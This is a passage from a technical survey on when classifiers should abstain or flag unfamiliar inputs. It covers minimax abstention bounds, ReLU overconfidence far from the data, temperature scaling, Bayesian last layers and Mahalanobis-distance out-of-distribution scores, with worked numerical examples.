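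Two experiments on handwritten letters tested a variant that needs no training labels. The first repeated images that the classifier had got wrong many times, as a spammer might. A method that examines each image separately fails this test, because an attacker can exploit a single accepted error by repeating it. The second gave capitals to a classifier trained on lower-case letters. The variant rejected mostly the repeated images in the first test and mostly the capitals in the second, and the classifier was highly accurate on the images that remained.

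Kalai and Kanade return to a fixed cost $\alpha$ for each abstention, with an error costing 1. They consider every classifier $g$ that fits the training labels and choose the abstention probabilities $a_i$ for the test inputs $x_i$ to minimise the worst loss that any of them could imply:

$$\min_{a}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl( a_i\,\alpha + (1 - a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ne h(x_i)] \Bigr)$$

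The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if $g$ and $h$ disagree and 0 otherwise. The calculation contains nothing unknown, since it uses only the training examples and the unlabelled test inputs. The resulting expected loss is at most

$$\alpha\,|P - Q|_{\text{TV}} + \frac{2v \log_2 (3n)}{n}$$

where the total variation distance $|P - Q|_{\text{TV}}$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a total variation distance of 0.1, $v = 10$ and a million examples, the bound is 0.01 for the shift plus 0.0004 for ordinary error. Counting the cost of abstention directly, instead of limiting rejections on $P$, is what avoids the square root.

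This method can answer more often than a rule that abstains everywhere outside the support. Suppose the training data cover a region containing 90% of the test distribution. Someone who knew the region could abstain outside it, for a loss of $0.1\alpha$ plus the usual error inside. The minimisation includes that option, so the method's worst-case loss is no higher. The method can also answer inputs outside the region if the consistent classifiers agree about them, as the intervals do about 50.

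Kalai and Kanade also prove a tighter bound, which has the same form as Taylor's total:

$$\min_{d \ge 1}\; \alpha \sum_x \max\{0,\; Q(x) - d\,P(x)\} + d\,\frac{2v\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

The last fraction replaces Taylor's training cost of 1. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the test inputs are uniform on [0, 0.5]. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the first bound adds 0.05 for the shift. But no test input is more than twice as probable as it was in training, so setting $d = 2$ removes the first term and doubles the second to about 0.0009. Taylor's policy requires both distributions to be known, while Kalai and Kanade reach nearly the same guarantee from samples.

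These results depend heavily on the assumption that the family contains the true labelling. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier in the family still has an error rate of $\eta$ on both distributions, no method can in general guarantee error and rejection rates that total less than about $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1%, this limit is about 10%, up to a constant factor. Both papers also warn that abstentions may fall unevenly on different groups of people, and that abstaining is no substitute for collecting representative data.

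### Knowing what one knows

A robot or a website may have to respond to each input as it arrives. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied this setting with an adversary choosing the inputs. At each step the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know", in which case it receives the label. The probability that it ever gives a wrong answer must be small, and the number of times it outputs "I don't know" must be limited.

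One of their algorithms keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the labels seen so far and answers only if they all agree. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and receives the correct label, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. In their example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 labels before it can predict every group.

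In another example, each input is a vector of three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Suppose the learner has seen that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. It can then infer that [0, 1, 1] costs 2 without having seen it, because that vector is the first minus the second. These two observations don't determine the cost of [0, 0, 1].

Forbidding mistakes can greatly increase the number of labels a learner needs. Some rules output "yes" only when each of several yes-or-no conditions holds. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure can learn such a rule over 40 variables with at most 41 mistakes, while one that may not guess could need on the order of a million labels, since the bound grows as $2^{n/2}$ for $n$ variables. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the framework as the extreme case in which a mistake carries an infinite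 penalty and an abstention a finite one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn when mistakes are forbidden, which is one reason they give the system its test inputs in advance.

### Rejecting a whole test set

Both Rejectron and Kalai and Kanade's method repeatedly have to find the classifier in the family that makes the fewest errors on some set of labelled examples. Finding it exactly is intractable even for very simple families. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster methods by letting the learner reject the entire test set. If the learner accepts the test set, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution. The learner must also accept with high probability when the training and test distributions are the same.

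The basic test compares the training and test sets on the averages of the input variables and of products of a few variables at a time. This works when the true labelling always lies between two simple polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The averages determine the expected squared gap between the polynomials, so if the averages match, the gap is small on the test distribution too, and a classifier fitted to the training data will also work on the test data.

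For halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary, there is an algorithm that runs in time $m^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ when the training data are normally distributed, where $m$ is the number of input variables and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. It assumes nothing about the test distribution. For some other families, certifying the answers is much harder than ordinary learning. For convex sets, certification requires time exponential in $m$, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt{m}$.

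*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, deciding whether to reject a whole test set is about as hard as deciding about each input, although it looks much easier. When a learner rejects a test set, it has in effect told the test inputs apart from the training inputs. The proof turns this into a weak test for single inputs, strengthens it by dividing the input space into regions, and rejects the regions that contain almost only test inputs. It follows that even halfspaces are hard to learn in this general setting, because an efficient method would also solve a learning problem widely believed to be intractable. This obstacle disappears for halfspaces if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

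Faster methods for rejecting single inputs exist when the training distribution is known and well behaved. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for a polynomial that is much larger on test inputs than on training inputs with the same predicted label, reject the test inputs where it is largest, and repeat. For logical formulas that are true when every condition in at least one of several lists holds, this gives the first algorithm whose running time is slightly worse than polynomial when the training inputs are uniformly random. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, where an agent imitating an expert must decide when to stop.

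*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, November 2026) established a limit on such improvements. It applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, which include many forms of gradient descent. Even for the overlap of two halfspaces with normally distributed training data, their running time must grow as $m^{\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, so halving the error quadruples the exponent. This holds whether the learner rejects single inputs or whole test sets.

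### From guarantees to distances

These methods are hard to apply to the networks that people use for images and text. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units when the training inputs are bounded. For a much broader class of networks, it is exponential, and the exponent in the paper's bound doubles with each added layer.

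Taylor's policy needs the probability of each input in training and in testing, but densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Considering all the consistent classifiers is no easier. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so for almost any label, some network that fits the training set perfectly would give that label to a new photograph. Without further restrictions on the family, Kalai and Kanade's bound is useless because $v$ is larger than $n$.

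Some practical methods still use a ratio. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, base their abstention scores on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that the best way to choose between two explanations of an observation is to take the ratio of how probable each makes it. Their scores consistently outperformed existing ones on image and language tasks with shifted inputs.

More often, engineers use distance to the training data as a substitute. A small distance suggests that similar inputs were reasonably common in training, but it doesn't show how common they are in testing or whether the training labels determine the answer. In the example with weighted costs, [0, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] are both a distance of 1 from the nearest vector the learner has seen, but only the first has a known cost. The vector [100, 0, 0] is 99 away, but its cost is certainly 100.

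Distance is a better guide when similar inputs have similar correct answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes such an assumption, called local generalization, about an agent that can consult a mentor. Under this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is no harder than ordinary online learning. For a neural network, whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the feature space. For instance, features that ignore a photograph's date would remove Taylor's timestamp problem.

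## Why softmax confidence need not fall with distance

A classifier already produces a softmax confidence for every input, so separate distance scores would be unnecessary if this confidence fell as inputs moved away from the training data. A classifier with a single input number $x$ shows why it need not. Suppose its two logits are $x$ and $-x$, and all the training examples lie near 1 and −1. For positive $x$ the confidence is

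$$\frac{e^{x}}{e^{x} + e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

The confidence is 0.881 at $x = 1$, among the training examples, and 0.99995 at $x = 5$, four units from the nearest one. It depends only on the distance from 0, where the two classes meet. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, point out that the confidence from the last layer of an ordinary deep classifier likewise depends on how far the features are from the decision boundaries, not how far they are from the training data.

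### ReLU networks far from the data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of the input space, and within a region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. Because there are finitely many regions, a ray from the origin through an input $x$, made up of the points $\alpha x$ for growing $\alpha$, eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows.

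Suppose that from $\alpha = 1$ onwards the two logits are $2\alpha + 1$ and $1.5\alpha + 3$. At $\alpha = 1$ the second class has a confidence of 82%. This falls to 50% at $\alpha = 4$, where the logits are equal. The first logit is larger from then on, and by $\alpha = 20$ the confidence in the first class is 99.97%. Confidence can fall for a while along a ray, but the logit with the steepest slope eventually becomes the largest, and the confidence in its class keeps rising.

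Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this in general. For almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers that use only ReLUs or a close variant. It also requires that no two classes have identical rows in the matrix $V$ of any region, because the gap between their logits would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition everywhere far from the data. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which the two steepest logits have exactly the same slope.

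The theorem's most restrictive condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also warns that people often overstate the scope of results like this one, which concern ReLU networks specifically.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, every unit outputs nearly zero when the input is far from every centre, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax probabilities approach $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away the input must be for the probabilities to come within a given margin of $1/K$. For example, with ten classes, basis functions of unit scale, and weights whose differences between any two classes sum to at most 100, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is about 2.64 units from every centre.

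One proposed way to reduce overconfidence in ordinary networks is to train them on noise images as well as real ones, with an extra penalty for high confidence on the noise. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) takes a similar approach. Half of each training batch consists of artificial inputs, on which the network learns to spread its confidence evenly across the classes. In one of the paper's comparisons, the error rate on ordinary test inputs rose from 5.79% to 7.52%.

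### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective for modern networks. An engineer picks the $T$ that makes the correct labels in a calibration set most probable. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature makes a classifier's probabilities more even but never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. They also warn that a classifier may label every example in a small calibration set correctly. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which gives the top class a probability of 1 for every input.

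Temperature scaling can correct the average confidence on inputs like those in the calibration set, but it cannot make confidence fall with distance. In the example with logits $x$ and $-x$, a temperature of 10 lowers the confidence to 0.55 at $x = 1$, among the training data, and to 0.73 at $x = 5$, but the confidence at $x = 50$ is still 0.99995. With two classes, no temperature changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. Dividing a ReLU network's logits by $T$ makes them grow more slowly along a ray, but the confidence still approaches 1.

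In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) tested this on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 97.1% on ordinary test images and 98.7% on the noise. After temperature scaling, the figures were 95.4% and 98.4%. The AUROC for detecting the noise was about 0.1 in both cases, far worse than chance, because the noise usually received higher confidence than the real images.

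### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues instead replaced the fixed weights of the last layer with a normal distribution over possible weights. Their method, the Laplace approximation, needs no retraining. It centres the distribution on the trained weights and sets its spread according to how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as the weights change.

Let $\phi$ be the feature vector, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the last-layer weights. For two classes, the probability of the first is approximately

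$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Doubling the features doubles the numerator, but far from the data it also nearly doubles the denominator, so the confidence levels off below 1. In the one-number example, the difference between the logits is $2x$, so the weight is 2. If the weight's variance is 1, the confidence still rises with distance, from 0.845 at $x = 1$ to 0.954 at $x = 5$, but it never exceeds 0.961. A variance of 16 lowers this limit to 0.69, but it also lowers the confidence at $x = 1$ to 0.68.

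On the magnified noise, this method reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence to 17.4%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes. Its confidence on ordinary images was still 92.8%, and the AUROC rose to 1.00. For a network trained on handwritten digits, however, confidence on the noise remained at 99.9%. A version that covered every layer reduced it to 55.6% but took about 24 times as long to make predictions. The proof applies only to two classes. Magnified noise was also a favourable test, because the researchers had used noise images to help set the spread of the weights.

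Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig acknowledged in a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data. The variance of the networks' output grows with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the logits. The paper adds a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which brings the probabilities back to uniform.

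Combining several ReLU networks does not solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that, under similar assumptions, several common uncertainty measures computed from such combinations also settle at fixed values far from the training data.

### The minimax argument

What should a classifier predict far from its training data? Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, answer this by supposing that the labels there could be anything. They set up a game in which the classifier chooses probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and an opponent then chooses the true label $k$ to make the loss as large as possible. One suitable loss is the Brier score:

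$$(1 - p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} p_j^2 \;=\; 1 - 2p_k + \sum_{j} p_j^2$$

The opponent picks the class with the lowest probability, which is at most $1/K$. The sum of the squared probabilities is at least $1/K$, so the loss is at least $1 - 1/K$, and only the uniform prediction reaches this minimum. With ten classes, the uniform prediction always has a loss of 0.9. A prediction that gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally could have a loss of 1.98.

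Inside the training domain, the classifier can use the probabilities it has learned, $p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$. If $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to that domain, the best prediction is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

For example, if a digit classifier gives an image a 99% probability of being a 4, but the image has only a 20% chance of belonging to the training domain, the mixture gives 4 a probability of about 28%. Liu and colleagues prove that the same form is optimal for a broad family of losses, including the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers.

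Estimating $q(x)$, they argue, requires a sense of how far $x$ is from the training data. They call a model distance aware if some summary $u(x)$ of its uncertainty, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{in}})\bigr), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{in}}}\, d_X(x, x')$$

Here $v$ is a monotonic function, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{in}}$ is the training domain, and $d_X$ is a meaningful measure of distance. For sentences, $d_X$ should compare meanings and not just words. The paper's standard example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples and becomes more uncertain farther from them. The paper's method, SNGP, is designed to give deep networks the same property.

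Like leverage, the definition taken literally fails to detect gaps in the training data. If half the training inputs are at −10 and half at 10, the average distance to them is 10 at the empty midpoint and also 10 at either group. The 2020 paper averages squared distances, which gives 100 at the midpoint and 200 at either group, so the midpoint counts as closer to the data than the training inputs themselves. A Gaussian process that assigns high similarity only to nearby inputs would correctly be more uncertain at the midpoint, so it would fail the formal definition. The minimax result requires only a good estimate of $q(x)$, which could also come from a density model.

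The argument also assumes the worst case for the true label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform prediction is conservative, and that it assumes the classes are so distinct that confusing any two would be a serious error. Their example is a cancer model given a case of a different cancer that needs completely different treatment. But a classifier trained on trucks may also be given a pickup truck, which was not one of its training classes. If "truck" counts as correct, a prediction of 90% truck with the rest spread evenly over nine other classes has a loss of about 0.01, while the uniform prediction has a loss of 0.9. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues avoided being this conservative by assuming that the true labelling came from a known family, which let their system answer some inputs far from the training data.

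In the game, one of the ten digits is always the right answer, but none is right when a digit classifier is shown a shoe. A uniform prediction is still a useful warning, though it describes the shoe no more correctly than any other set of digit probabilities.

### Why softmax often works anyway

Softmax confidence has some connection to unfamiliarity, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it detected out-of-distribution images much better than chance. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, high for pictures that mostly belonged to none of its classes. But its confidence distinguished them from ordinary test images with an AUROC of 0.95. The confidence of a film-review classifier separated film reviews from product reviews equally well.

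Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, offer an explanation. Each logit is the product of the length of the feature vector $z$, the length of that class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Training teaches the network to respond to the patterns that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns, which makes $z$ shorter, or contains them in unusual combinations, which makes it point less directly towards any class. Assuming evenly spread weight vectors of length 1, and features at equal angles to all the classes but the best match, they approximate the confidence as

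$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert z \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the best-matching class. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a confidence of 99.96%. A length of 5 and a cosine of 0.5 give 70%.

They tested how the weight vectors matter by fixing them in various arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three kinds of digit. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy, but only evenly spread or learned vectors were good at detecting pictures of clothing. In another test, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it was most confident about had visible features of digits.

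Pearce and colleagues argue that simple two-dimensional pictures of overconfidence are misleading. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an unfamiliar input is to scale up a familiar one, which also scales up its features. Scaling up an image makes it brighter, but real images have limited brightness, and it is not clear that a brighter digit should count as unfamiliar.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern across eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach the best constant guess, which for a classifier is how often each class appears in the training data. The features shrank from layer to layer, so the network's constant terms determined the output. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker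 designs to fool the network. They say they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

They used this tendency to make a system more cautious. Their network predicted a reward for each possible action: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on constant reward predictions will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became less like the training data, while a standard classifier trained without that option kept answering.

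### When softmax fails

Pearce and colleagues also measured how much the softmax layer limits the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 11.6 percentage points below a perfect score. A density model fitted to the same features reached 0.926, so they attributed 4.2 of those points to the softmax layer. Assuming the density model was accurate, they attributed the other 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose features overlapped with those of the training data. No score based only on the features, including a distance, could separate images with identical features. Networks pretrained on a large image collection had almost no such overlap on a separate set of tasks.

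These tests used datasets with few ambiguous images. On Dirty-MNIST, which has many ambiguous digits, softmax entropy did not separate digits from clothing. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that networks trained on the same data can differ widely in their entropy for the same unfamiliar input. In a one-dimensional example, they trained five networks on data that fell into two groups. Entropy was reliably high for ambiguous inputs near the training data, but in the gap between the groups it was high for some networks and low for others.

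They also proved that this must happen under certain conditions. Suppose a collection of networks has similar total uncertainty about two inputs but disagrees more about the first. Total uncertainty is the networks' average entropy plus their disagreement, so the average entropy must be lower for the first input. At least one network must therefore be less uncertain about the first input than about the second. In the earlier example, the networks disagree only about the shoe, yet each one is completely sure about the shoe and completely unsure about the scrawl.

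Mukhoti and colleagues add that not every type of network behaves this way. But they point out that feature density had a higher average AUROC than softmax on all five training datasets in Pearce and colleagues' own experiments.

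## Distance to class averages: Mahalanobis scores

Comparing a feature vector with the average feature vector of each class is one way to judge whether it resembles the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a score based on this comparison that works with an already trained classifier. The score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the features vary in each direction.

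### Computing the score

An engineer runs all $N$ training examples through the network and records their feature vectors $z_i$. The next step is to compute a mean for each class $c$, which has $N_c$ examples, and a single covariance matrix for all the classes together:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies around the class means and how the features vary together. The score of a new input with feature vector $z$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

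$$s(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class mean is at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from it in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. An offset of 2 is one standard deviation along the first axis, which is common, but four along the second, which almost no training example would reach. If the features are correlated, using $\Sigma^{-1}$ is equivalent to rotating the axes until they are uncorrelated and then dividing each squared offset by its variance.

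The score treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds as having the same shape. Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Apart from a constant, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is minus half the squared distance, which expands to

$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the class probabilities. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a softmax classifier's last layer. The match makes it plausible that the features are Gaussian but doesn't prove it, since the last layer has that form however the features are distributed. Because of the cancelled term, all the class densities can fall at once far from the data, so the score keeps information that the class probabilities lose.

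As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance. This method was about as accurate as the softmax layer on three image datasets.

### The original experiments and their extra steps

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They compared their score with softmax confidence and with ODIN, an earlier method that improves softmax confidence by using temperature scaling and slightly changing the input. They set each method's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

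| Score | House numbers detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

Input perturbation changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class, then recomputes the score. This helps if familiar images move closer by more than unfamiliar ones. The other extra step computes a score at each of several layers and adds the scores with different weights.

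The researchers chose $\varepsilon$ and the weights using 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they used for the test, so the detector for house numbers had already been tuned on house numbers. Someone deploying a classifier rarely knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be. ODIN had the same advantage, but softmax confidence needs no tuning. Without the extra steps, the Mahalanobis score was well behind ODIN.

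Lee and colleagues also tried tuning the score on adversarial images, made by altering ordinary ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the share of house numbers detected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. For LSUN, a collection of scenes, it fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. Both results were still well above the roughly 20% that softmax confidence detected. Networks trained on house numbers lost little and still detected at least 94% of the unfamiliar images.

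Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that the outliers used to train a detector may differ from those that appear in use. They proposed a test with three datasets, so that the outliers for tuning and testing come from different sources. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, also keeps the classes in its OOD tuning images separate from those in its test images. The choice of tuning set is still arbitrary, and Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that it can change the ranking of several leading detectors.

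The layer weights are particularly sensitive to the OOD set used to fit them. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted them with different OOD sets and found that early layers received the most weight for some medical images, and later layers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method needs no weights because it joins the features from the chosen layers into one vector before fitting the means and covariance. *TrustMix* (2026) takes a plain average of the distances at different layers. Many researchers use only the features just before the logits.

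### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that the score often fails on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

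$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \min_k\,\bigl[\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$, and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to the overall mean, computed with the overall covariance. The difference is high when the input fits every class much worse than it fits the training data as a whole.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows why this helps. Each input has 1,024 features, all with a standard deviation of 0.25, but only the first differs between classes. It averages −1 for one class and 1 for the other, while OOD inputs are centred at −3 and 3. A typical OOD input is therefore eight standard deviations from the nearest class on the first feature, which adds 64 to its score. The other 1,023 features each add about 1 to every input's score, and their total has a standard deviation of about 45. This noise partly hides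 the extra 64, so the AUROC was only 0.83.

On those other features, the overall Gaussian is almost the same as the class Gaussians, so the subtraction cancels the features' contribution and its noise. On the first feature, the overall Gaussian is much wider because it covers both classes, so the subtraction removes only about 8.5 of the 64. The AUROC rose to 1.00.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images were farther away on average in the 120 directions where the features varied most. In the remaining directions they were about as far away as familiar images, but those directions made up a large part of the total score. The relative version improved the AUROC on this task and two others:

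| Training data | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | DNA from 60 other classes | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

On the image tasks, the relative score beat softmax confidence by less than one percentage point. On the DNA data, the original Mahalanobis score got worse even as the classifier improved with further training: its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score improved and then levelled off.

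The gains were largest for networks pretrained on general data and used without further training. On the task of detecting requests that a virtual assistant was not built to handle, the relative score raised the AUROC of BERT, a language model, from 0.755 to 0.920. Fine-tuning BERT on the known types of request raised the AUROC to 0.979 with the original score and 0.976 with the relative one. A fine-tuned image network also did slightly better with the original score. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that do not distinguish the classes, which leaves less for the subtraction to correct. On the DNA task, however, the relative score still did much better after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.720 against 0.559.

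The subtraction can also remove a real warning. If an input in the simulation had an ordinary first feature but was 20 standard deviations from the mean on another, both distances would rise by about 400 and the relative score would hardly change. The original score would flag the input. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that directions with little variance can hold information critical for detection, even if they contribute little to classification. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, however, Ren and colleagues found that the directions with the most variance mattered more. The better choice of score therefore depends partly on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data, which an engineer often cannot know in advance.

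### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The score works well on some networks and badly on others that are just as accurate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared ImageNet classifiers by their false-positive rate, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. On NINCO, an OOD set that its creators had checked to exclude images of ImageNet classes, the rate was 31.3% for one vision transformer and 58.2% for SwinV2, a more accurate classifier.

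Müller and Hein traced the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors. With about a thousand Gaussian features, the vectors in a class should all have nearly the same length, because the random variations in individual features largely average out. But the lengths of SwinV2's vectors varied greatly within and between classes, and images with short vectors received low distances whether or not they were familiar. The score detected every OOD vector when they doubled the vectors' lengths and none when they halved them. Even a vector of zeros was scored as familiar.

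For example, suppose the class means are (10, 0) and (0, 4), and the two features are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 4. A vector at (−6, 0) is nearest to the second mean, and its score is (36 + 16)/4 = 13. Shrinking the vector to (−0.6, 0) lowers the score to about 4.1, although the vector still points directly away from the first mean and at a right angle to the second.

Mahalanobis++ removes the effect by scaling every feature vector to length 1:

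$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The engineer does this before computing the means and covariance, and again for each new input. In the example, both vectors become (−1, 0), so they get the same score.

The scaling also made the Gaussian assumption more realistic. SwinV2's features had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and scaling brought their distribution closer to a Gaussian. It also made the classes' variances more alike, and a measure of how much they differed from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. For the vision transformer that had done well from the start, this measure was 0.05 both before and after scaling.

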